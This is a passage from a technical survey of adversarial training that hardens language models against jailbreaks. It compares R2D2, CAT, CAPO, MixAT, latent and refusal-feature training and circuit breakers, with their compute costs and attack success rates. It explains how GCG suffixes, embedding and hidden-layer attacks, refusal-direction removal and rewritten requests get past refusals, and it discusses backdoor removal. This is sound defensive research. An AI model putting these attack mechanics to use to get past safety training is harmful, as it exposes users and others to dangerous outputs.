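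The first attempts at adversarial training for chat models avoided this computation by not searching for attacks during training. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on ordinary instructions and, 20% of the time, on harmful prompts paired with refusals. People had written these prompts to trick a chatbot. Optimised suffixes succeeded 96% of the time, whether or not the training included the harmful prompts. Further training of a model that already followed instructions brought the success rate to 95%.

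The researchers also tried adding an away loss. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they reduced the share of harmful prompts to 10% or 5%, it repeated a single token. They did not measure its robustness because the model was unusable.

These results are weaker evidence against adversarial training than they look. Even without an attack, the models trained on refusals complied with 94% and 89% of harmful requests, so the training had barely taught them to refuse plain requests. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test searching for new attacks against the model as it trained.

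### How R2D2 reuses its attacks

R2D2 keeps the search but spreads it over the whole training run. Mazeika and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on fast adversarial training for images. If the weights have changed only slightly since the last attack, the old suffix is a good place to start looking for the next one. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Set up a pool of 180 test cases, each with a harmful request, a suffix and the harmful answer that the attack aims for.
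2. Draw 8 cases at random and improve each suffix with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Compute the toward and away losses on those cases and the retain loss on ordinary conversations, then update the weights.
4. Return the improved cases to the pool and repeat. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 such updates on the base version of Mistral 7B. At 20 minutes per attack, running full GCG attacks on 8 cases per update would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. The whole R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

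Saving compute this way weakens the attacks. With these settings, a suffix receives about 40 steps of GCG on average before it is reset, compared with 500 in a full attack. Training on these weaker attacks still made the model more resistant to full-strength GCG, which succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG for longer, it still could not make the harmful answers probable. The gains were smaller against PAIR and TAP, which don't use suffixes. They concluded that training may need several different kinds of attack, which makes the compute each one requires matter more.

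### Counting the passes

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search over suffixes with a continuous attack. They compared the computation required by R2D2 with that required by two methods that use this attack, CAT (their basic form of continuous adversarial training) and CAPO.

Refreshing one R2D2 suffix takes five GCG steps, which is 5 × 513 = 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, or 2,570 in all. A continuous attack takes ten steps with one pass of each kind, or 20 in all, so the refresh uses 128.5 times as many passes. A backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, and counting it as two passes lowers the ratio to about 86. The 2,570 passes only refresh an existing suffix, whereas a complete 500-step GCG attack would need nearly 13,000 times as many passes as the continuous attack.

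The measured times show a similar difference. With Mistral 7B on one A100, one R2D2 update took 1,567.8 seconds and one CAT update took 3.2 seconds. The R2D2 update took 490 times as long, but its batch was four times as large, so it took about 122 times as long per example.

Their headline figure, 299 times less computation, compares whole training runs. For R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,000 updates, each with 224 ordinary examples and 32 attacked ones. For CAPO they count 360 updates with 64 attacked examples each and no ordinary ones:

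$$\begin{aligned}
\text{R2D2:}\quad & 2{,}000 \times \big[(224 + 64 + 32 \times 513 \times 5) + (224 + 64 + 32 \times 5)\big] = 165{,}632{,}000\\
\text{CAPO:}\quad & 360 \times 2 \times (128 + 64 \times 10) = 552{,}960
\end{aligned}$$

In the R2D2 line, the first inner bracket counts forward passes and the second counts backward passes. The 64 and the 128 appear because every attacked example needs one pass for the safe answer and one for the harmful answer. Dividing the totals gives 299.5.

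This ratio is much less certain than the ratio per attack. Mazeika and colleagues give R2D2's settings as 500 updates with 8 attacked cases each, not 2,000 with 32. That makes the search one sixteenth as large, so R2D2 needs only about 19 times as many passes as CAPO. The reported running time doesn't show which count is right. At 1,567.8 seconds per update, 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours, far more than the 128 reported, while 500 updates of a quarter the size would take about 54. Both counts use five GCG steps per refresh, so the ratio per attack is 128.5 in either case.

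R2D2 also trained a base model to hold a conversation during adversarial training, which is why seven eighths of its batch was ordinary dialogue, whereas CAPO started from models already trained as assistants.

### What a training run costs in dollars

*MIXAT* estimates costs for Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. Its figure for R2D2 comes from the running time that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the hidden layers, while MixAT applies a continuous attack to both plain and paraphrased requests.

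| Method | GPUs | Training time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | $192 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | $20 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | $8.30 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | $11.20 |
| MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | $80.20 |

The last row shows that even limited use of a search over text can account for most of the training time. Training took nearly eight times as long as MixAT alone on the same kind of GPU, although only 10% of the training samples used GCG suffixes and the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 500.

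Dividing these costs by the reduction in attack success rate changes the comparison again. Zephyr-7B without a defence had a worst-case attack success rate of 100% on 40 requests. R2D2 reduced this to 77.5%, at a cost of about $8.50 per percentage point. The released CAT model reached 70%, at about 67 cents per point, and MixAT reached 15%, at about 13 cents. Adding GCG to MixAT lowered the rate to 7.5%, at more than $9 for each further point. This last reduction amounts to only three of the 40 requests, and repeated attacks on a single MixAT model gave rates between 12.5% and 17.5%, so the cost per point of adding GCG is very uncertain.

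A large company could easily afford any of these sums. Costs rise roughly in line with model size, and MixAT on a 32-billion-parameter model still cost only $52.70. The expense matters more to university groups, which need many runs to find good settings, and to anyone who wants to use full-strength text attacks on a large dataset. At 20 minutes per attack and the $1.50 per A100-hour implied by the table, attacking 100,000 prompts once would cost about $50,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the attacks would become outdated as training changed the model.

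Testing a model can take more compute than training it. According to *MIXAT*, running GCG on 240 requests would take six days (144 GPU-hours) on one A100 for each model tested. That is more than the entire R2D2 training run and about 18 times as much as training MixAT. Because testing takes so much compute, many results in this field are based on 40 requests.

### One-step and precomputed attacks

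Finding an attack with one gradient step takes even less compute than with ten. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2B with CAPO using a single attack step, equal in size to the maximum permitted shift. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points for the ten-step version. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 2.5 to 5 points, compared with 1.4 to 4.4 with ten steps.

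Using one attack step therefore made the model slightly less useful but, on this evidence, no less robust. However, its apparent advantage in robustness amounts to four requests out of 40, and GCG was the only attack in the comparison. One step also saves less computation than it might seem to. By the counting method above, each CAPO example still needs 6 passes, down from 24, because the model has to train on the safe and harmful answers after the attack.

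Computing the attacks once, before training starts, would remove the search from the training loop. *MIXAT* tests this by generating every adversarial example against the original model. On Zephyr-7B, the worst-case attack success rate was 25%, compared with 12.5% when attacks were generated during training. On Llama3-8B, it was 52.5%, compared with 25%. (The paper's detailed table gives 15% instead of 12.5% and 55% instead of 52.5%.) This is probably because the model soon learns to resist the stored attacks and then gains little from further training on them, whereas a fresh search would find new weaknesses.

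The models trained on stored attacks were also somewhat more useful. On Llama3-8B, compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 40% to 56%. Part of the lost robustness may therefore reflect gentler training, which a developer could get by weakening a live attack. Still, the worst-case rate doubled on both models, which is good evidence for repeating the search. R2D2's pool is a compromise between the two approaches, since it stores attacks but keeps updating them.

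### Training on short suffixes

Developers who want to train on real text can use shorter attack suffixes. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that to resist a suffix of M tokens, a model only needs training on suffixes whose length grows with the square root of M. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, the defender needs to double the length used in training.

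The mathematical support comes from a much simpler system. Fu and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear parts. It sees N worked examples of a linear relationship and predicts the answer to a new case. The attacker adds M further examples and may shift each one by a limited distance. After training against M_train shifted examples, the model's error under an attack with M_test of them is at most

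$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where d is the number of values in each example and O(·) hides constant factors. Only the last term depends on the attack. It stays the same when M_test grows fourfold and M_train doubles, because both the top and the bottom of the fraction grow sixteenfold. The result concerns growth rates, so it can't tell a developer that, say, 11 tokens of training will stop a 120-token attack. The attack in the proof also just makes predictions worse, whereas a jailbreak steers the model to a particular harmful answer.

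Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks rose with the ratio √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training, with correlations above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes cut success rates by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks six times as long. Many other formulas in which longer attack suffixes raise the success rate and longer training suffixes lower it would also produce such a correlation, so the results support training on short suffixes better than they support the exact square root.

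The link was less consistent for suffix attacks that the models had not trained against, in some cases because training had already brought their success close to zero. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites requests, fell from 84% to 42% on the older chat model Vicuna-7B after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. Training on longer suffixes evidently improves a model's resistance to suffix attacks but adds little protection against rewritten requests.

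Training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 and 20.4 hours with 50. Shortening the suffix from 50 tokens to 20 therefore cuts training time by about a third. This is useful but much smaller than the hundredfold saving per attack from working with embeddings, because GCG still has to run the model on hundreds of candidates at every step, however short the suffix is.

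### Whether defenders can outspend attackers

Attackers also have compute, and a defence that needs more of it each year to keep up with them may not last. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how the compute used for attack and defence grows together. They mostly used classifiers, which are language models adapted to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether an email is spam, because a wrong label is easy to recognise and even tiny models can do the task. Their adversarially trained models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

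Each round of training added 200 new GCG attacks on the current model to a growing pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round required more.

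Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. Their results follow a pattern that can be written as

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

where D is the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation the attack needs. If s were 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the defender's budget would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much. The slope was below 1 at every model size, which favours the attacker, and lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training. Training on suffixes gave no model reliable protection against the same kind of attack placed at the start of the prompt.

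The slope compares rates of growth, not totals, so it is less discouraging for defenders than it first appears. A developer trains the model once and the protection applies to every later user, while an attacker usually has to search again for each new request. However, attackers can share what they find, and some attacks carry over between models. In one test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, suffixes optimised on a different model drew harmful answers from Qwen3-8B on 15% of requests.

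Larger models may also favour the defender. In the spam task, for a given amount of adversarial training, attacks on larger models required more compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it, though this extrapolates far beyond the spam-filter results.

Results on chat models only partly support it. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. To succeed on half of the requests, GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the larger model, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Most of GCG's increase comes from the extra computation needed to run a model 14 times the size. None of these models had adversarial training, so the comparison shows the effect of size alone.

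The defender's side of these curves also comes from training against GCG, the most computationally intensive way to train. Howe and colleagues note that attacks on a model's internal representations find adversarial examples with less computation and could change the slope in the defender's favour, but they did not test this.

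## Attacking embeddings and hidden layers instead of text

Continuous attacks avoid the slow search over tokens, but the model then trains on inputs that nobody could type. This training is useful only if resistance to such inputs carries over to real jailbreaks. The evidence that it does is good for optimised suffixes and much less consistent for requests that an attacker has rewritten.

### CAT, step by step

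CAT, the basic method of Xhonneux and colleagues, trains on harmful requests, each with a harmful answer y_h. The safe answer y_s is always the same one-sentence refusal. One update works as follows:

1. Look up the embedding of every token in a harmful request.
2. Add a shift δᵢ to each embedding and adjust the shifts over ten gradient steps, so that the harmful answer becomes more probable.
3. Compute the toward and away losses on the shifted request and the retain loss on ordinary conversations.
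4. Update the weights, then start again with new requests and new shifts.

Each step of the attack is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log P_\theta(y_h \mid e + \delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

where e stands for the original embeddings. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, up or down, so every number in an embedding moves by the same small amount α. The condition on the right keeps each shifted embedding inside a ball of radius ε around the original.

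The radius is expressed as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. It is 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B. For Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, the main text gives 0.1 but the table of settings gives 0.3. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are about 1.4 times the average length apart, so even a shift of 0.3 leaves an embedding much closer to the original token than to an unrelated one.

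With the weights that Xhonneux and colleagues chose, the loss is

$$L = -0.5\log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat{x}) + 0.5\log P_\theta(y_h \mid \hat{x}) - \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first two terms are the toward and away losses on the shifted request x̂. The third is the retain loss. There are seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

In early experiments the away loss tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The cut-off that prevents this is −5 (−7.5 for Llama 2), and below it the loss keeps only a thousandth of its slope. A log-probability of −5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. The toward loss has a cut-off of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the refusal. (The formula in the paper flattens the losses above the cut-offs instead of below them. This is probably a misprint, since the appendix describes clamping low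 values.)

CAT also freezes the original weights and trains LoRA adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. CAT puts adapters on all linear layers and stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision, which saves a lot of memory. CAPO uses the same attack with a preference loss.

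### Attacking the hidden layers

Embeddings are only the first of the many sets of numbers that a model computes from a prompt. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the attack deeper. If f is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g the part after it, their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

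This is the min-max problem from image recognition, except that the change δ is applied inside the network. The attack is untargeted, meaning it makes the desired answer y less likely without specifying what should replace it.

The argument for attacking hidden layers is that developers can't list every prompt that will make a model fail. Hidden layers represent concepts more compactly and abstractly than text does, so a small shift there may trigger a failure that would otherwise need a very unusual prompt. Some of the resulting states can't be produced by any real input. Casper and colleagues see this as useful because the attack may reach failures nobody has found, but it could also train the model against failures that will never happen. To reduce that risk, they kept the shifted activations within the range seen in the current batch.

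Casper and colleagues had mixed results on language models. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, each a keyword that made the model produce a particular string of nonsense. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples under random shifts, embedding attacks or latent attacks, and checked how well this removed the backdoors. Latent attacks worked better than embedding attacks with one dataset and worse with another, although the backdoors were the same. Under some settings, all three kinds of training entrenched a backdoor further. They did not test jailbreaks.

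A targeted latent attack pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, gives the attack the loss

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\theta(y_h \mid h + \delta) - \log\big(1 - P_\theta(y_s \mid h + \delta)\big)$$

where h stands for the activations in the attacked layers. The model's own loss swaps y_h and y_s and adds a retain loss on requests without any attack. For jailbreaks, the attack shifts layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own limit on size. It changes only the positions that belong to the prompt, because the attack and the model are optimised on different answers.

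Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on toward and away losses, first with no attack and then with attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden layers. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Original model | Trained without an attack | Trained with both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
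| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement. Adding the attacks to training helped further in every test except direct requests, most clearly against the PAIR jailbreak, which worked better after plain refusal training than before it. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The absolute rates are uncertain because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the replies their automatic judge counted as harmful were false positives.

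This comparison can't separate the effects of the latent and embedding attacks. The Llama 2 experiments also included the embedding attack alone, and adding the latent attack gave the best average robustness without increasing the number of passes. Training with an untargeted latent attack worked about as well as training with the targeted one against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

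Sheshadri and colleagues also combined latent attacks with DPO to remove backdoors from five models that would become harmful when a prompt contained a secret keyword. The attack made the model prefer the harmful answer in each pair, and DPO trained it to prefer the harmless one despite the attack. Training did not use the keyword. On one model, a harmlessness score, measured with the keyword present, rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with DPO alone and to 2.78 with latent attacks added. DPO alone generally did little to remove the backdoors and strengthened one of them. DPO with latent attacks succeeded on all five models. The untargeted attack was much less effective against backdoors, though it was tested on different models and triggers.

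Both groups found latent training hard to configure. The results depend on the choice of layers and the size of the shifts, and neither has an obvious correct setting.

### Removing the refusal direction

A latent attack can be cheaper still if researchers know in advance which way to push. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, build on an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find this direction at a given layer, they average the activations at the end of 500 harmful requests, do the same for 500 harmless ones, and subtract:

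$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

H is the set of harmful requests and B the set of harmless ones. The attack then replaces a request's activation h with

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}_B$$

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and r̄_B is the average component of harmless requests along it. Suppose a bomb request has a value of 8 along the refusal direction and harmless requests average 1 (the numbers are invented). The attack changes the 8 to 1 and leaves everything else about the activation alone. The model still has the information that the request is about bombs, but it has lost its most obvious sign that the request is harmful. Setting the value to zero instead damaged the model in early tests, probably because harmless requests don't average zero.

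During training, Yu and colleagues recompute the direction from fresh samples of requests, remove it from the harmful ones and train the model to refuse anyway. The model therefore has to learn other ways of recognising harm. They don't need to search for the direction because they compute it from the averages.

Their analysis of real jailbreaks gives the best available reason to think that latent attacks resemble attacks on text. On three models, they collected successful jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten templates, and measured how each kind of attack shifted the activations. Although the four attacks work in very different ways, they all shifted the activations away from the refusal direction, far more than would be expected by chance.

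Yu and colleagues then reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the refusal component at its average value for the original harmful requests. Almost all of the attacks stopped working. This shows that the jailbreaks depended on lowering the component, but it doesn't show that this is all they do. The same result would occur if a high refusal component made the model refuse nearly any prompt. And because they selected only successful jailbreaks, we should expect some fall along a direction that tracks refusal.

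### Latent attacks without a harmful target

Targeted attacks repeatedly push a model towards one prepared answer, and removing the refusal direction mostly produces direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also get harmful material out of models as fiction, computer code or text in another language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier latent training covers too few of these behaviours. (This is a different group from the Anthropic researchers who studied automated alignment research.)

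Their attack has no harmful answer to aim for. It learns 64 directions at once, adds each in turn to the activations at layer 10, and measures the resulting shift at layer 20. For direction k, the average shift over a batch of eight harmful requests is a vector c_k. The attack adjusts the directions over ten steps to maximise

$$\|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(C), \qquad C = [c_1, \dots, c_{64}]$$

This is the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values, which measure how far C's columns extend in each independent direction. It grows when the shifts are large, when one direction has a similar effect on different requests, and when different directions have different effects. For example, the nuclear norm for two shifts of length 1 is 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

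This objective does not include a measure of harm, but in one run the share of outputs counted as harmful rose from 17% with random directions to 72% after two steps, then stayed between 62% and 72%. The model normally refuses these requests, so a large and consistent change in its behaviour often means it complies. Some directions also came to specialise in producing code, and others in role-play or foreign-language text.

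The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all 64 directions. On harmless requests, a KL penalty keeps its answers close to the original model's, even with the shifts applied. Chen, Wang and colleagues retrained three models and compared them with versions trained by the earlier methods. The first four columns below give average harmfulness scores for Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is safer. The last column gives the share of borderline but harmless requests that the model refused.

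| Training | GCG | TAP | Other languages | Disguised as code | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted latent | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Refusal feature | 6.2 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 18.9 | 16.7% |
| Target-free | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

The earlier methods hardly helped against requests disguised as code. Target-free training cut the score on these requests by about three quarters on Qwen and by more than 60% on the other two models. It helped less against TAP, which repeatedly rewrites the request, and its improvement over the earlier methods was also smaller. The over-refusal figures probably make target-free training look slightly better than it is, because its training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, though none of the test prompts themselves. On Mistral 7B, it refused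 slightly more harmless requests than refusal-feature training did.

Another experiment supports the explanation that variety matters. With everything else held constant, training Qwen against the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 protected it as well as training against all 512. Training against a single targeted direction protected it less, and ordinary refusal training without any attack protected it least.

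### Circuit breakers

Another approach changes a model's hidden layers without attacking them. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduces representation rerouting, which trains the model so that its activations on harmful material point in directions unrelated to the original model's. The model can then no longer use these activations to continue a harmful answer. A second loss term keeps activations close to the original model's on ordinary conversations and refusals.

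In latent adversarial training, the developer specifies the output, a refusal, and trains the model to produce it even under the worst shift that the search can find. With circuit breakers, the developer specifies what should happen inside the model and leaves the output open, so an interrupted answer may turn into gibberish instead of a refusal. Circuit breakers also depend more on the training examples, because the method doesn't search for harmful states that the data misses. The paper reports that the mix of training data affects which harmful inputs activate the circuit breakers.

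The method acts on harmful answers already in progress, which ordinary refusals often fail to stop. In one test, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the beginning of a harmful answer. The activations of the version with circuit breakers diverged from the original model's, as intended, and often grew much larger.

The paper also reported strong resistance to embedding attacks with no limit on the size of the shifts. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and succeeded on every request, so the original test had overestimated this kind of robustness. Schwinn acknowledges that this doesn't mean circuit breakers fail against text attacks, because an attacker without access to the weights can't shift embeddings. The result doesn't favour adversarial training either, since unlimited embedding attacks also broke every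 model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained.

### Whether robustness carries over to real text

The most direct evidence comes from attacking these models with text after they have trained only on vectors. Xhonneux and colleagues did this for five models trained with CAT, using 40 harmful requests. The table gives success rates before and after training. (The paper labels the Zephyr model as CAPO in its results table, but its text and settings identify it as CAT.)

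| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Training clearly made the models more robust to GCG and AutoDAN, even though it included neither attack. It also made them robust to prompts with 64 examples of compliance, which are very different from a small shift in embeddings. Before training, these prompts succeeded on 85% of requests with Phi-3-mini and all requests with Mistral 7B, but afterwards they succeeded on none. Xhonneux and colleagues judged these replies by hand because some were too garbled for the automatic judge. In a related test, training with CAPO's loss but no attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage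 points, which suggests that the embedding attack produces the robustness to GCG.

A model can also falsely appear robust to gradient-based attacks such as GCG if training has made its gradients useless to an attacker. The unlimited embedding attack helps to rule this out. It follows the same gradients and drove the loss to zero on every model, so the gradients were still useful.

Xhonneux and colleagues measured how low a continuous attack and GCG could each bring the loss on a harmful answer, and found that the two losses were almost perfectly correlated across models (r = 0.99, p = 0.0075). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the figures fit a sample of just four models. With four points, the usual p-value for a correlation is exactly 1 − |r|, so r = 0.9925 gives 0.0075. The models were all versions of Gemma 2B trained with CAPO under different settings. The correlation therefore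 shows that making one small model more resistant to embedding attacks also made it more resistant to GCG. It doesn't show whether the relationship holds for other models or for attacks that rewrite the request.

### A theory based on linear regression

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (ICLR 2026). As in the work on short suffixes, they use the simplified transformer that predicts a new case from N worked examples. They add an embedding matrix W, which multiplies each example before the transformer processes it.

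In training, the attacker shifts the embedded examples by up to ε each to make the prediction as wrong as possible. In testing, a different attacker shifts the last M examples before the embedding, by up to ρ each. The first attack stands for CAT and the second for a jailbreak suffix. The exact training problem is too hard to solve, so Fu and Wang solve a simpler one whose loss is never lower than the original. They prove that the resulting model's error under the second attack is at most

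$$O\!\left(\frac{\big(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

where σᵢ(W) are the d singular values of the embedding matrix and σ_min is the smallest. For a given matrix, a larger ε makes the first term smaller. Training on larger shifts of the embeddings therefore lowers the limit on the error that shifts of the input can cause, which is the kind of carry-over that needs explaining.

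The explanation is incomplete in two ways. First, it models the text attack as a small continuous shift rather than a swap of one word for another, so it leaves out the step from vectors to words, which is the part most in doubt. Second, a smaller bound on the error doesn't always mean a better model. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, the predictions shrink to zero as ε grows if the embedding matrix stays the same. A model that always predicts zero can't be misled by the examples it is given, but it is also useless, like an assistant that refuses every request.

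The bound also suggests a change to CAT. It is smaller when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. Take two singular values and ε = 1. Values of 2 and 1 give (16 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 8.5 for the part that depends on W and ε, whereas two values of 1.5, with the same average, give about 1.7. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT's loss:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}} = L_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i(W) - \bar{\sigma}(W)\big)^2$$

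Here σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength of the penalty. They compared this method, ER-CAT, with CAT on six models, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts at each. Usefulness is the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length. Three of the models show how much the results vary:

| Model and training | Usefulness | GCG success | PAIR success |
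|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, CAT | 36.7% | 12.6% | 7.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, ER-CAT | 65.1% | 16.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 67.5% | 23.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, ER-CAT | 65.8% | 15.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAT | 45.7% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ER-CAT | 29.7% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

The new method kept Vicuna much more useful but made it less robust. On Llama 2 it improved robustness with little loss of usefulness, and on Llama 3.1 it greatly reduced usefulness for almost no gain in robustness. When Fu and Wang added the penalty, they also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, and that reduction alone could explain Vicuna's gain in usefulness. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 made little consistent difference. The experiment therefore provides only weak support for the penalty or the theory behind it.

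### Attacks that rewrite the request

The results for PAIR are the strongest evidence that robustness to embedding attacks does not carry over to every text attack. In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT greatly reduced the success of GCG on both Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B, but it made no difference to PAIR's success on Phi-3-mini and reduced it only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral 7B. Testing with GCG alone would have made both models look fairly safe.

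The training doesn't always fail against rewritten requests. PAIR's success on Zephyr fell from 87.5% to 10%, and Fu and Wang's version of CAT reduced it on all six of their models. On a later version of Mistral 7B, for example, it fell from 56% to 12.2%. But that model's usefulness score also fell, from 91% to 15.8%, so it may have become worse at answering requests of any kind. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were more encouraging, as PAIR's success fell from 46.2% to 15.2% while usefulness fell from 91.1% to 77.1%. Protection against rewritten requests evidently depends on the model and the training settings, and some of it comes with a loss of usefulness.

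Attacks on the hidden layers have similar gaps. Sheshadri and colleagues could still manually jailbreak their hardened Llama 3 model by presenting a harmful request as a question about history, a method similar to the past-tense rewrites that defeat ordinary safety fine-tuning. Earlier latent methods had only a small effect on requests disguised as code, which also suggests such gaps.

A likely reason is that CAT's ball surrounds the tokens of one particular request, so it contains slightly distorted versions of that request but not the same request recast as a story, a program or a historical question. Shifts in deeper layers may come closer to such changes in meaning, but they too stay close to the requests in the training data. Chen, Wang and colleagues say this limits all latent methods, including their own, because adding a vector to an activation moves it along a straight line, while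 the activations that real jailbreaks produce probably form a much more complicated shape.

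## Adversarial training as preference optimisation

CAT combines its toward, away and retain losses using hand-tuned weights and cut-offs. Preference optimisation already combines the first two and limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. Xhonneux and colleagues built CAPO on this idea. Other groups have put different attacks into preference pairs, but only some search for new attacks as the model changes.

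### The DPO and IPO losses

Given a reward model r, reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalises drift from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same goal without a separate reward model. The best possible solution to this problem has a known form:

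$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward as β log(P*/P_ref) plus β log Z(x), and Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that people prefer one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the margin

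$$h = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

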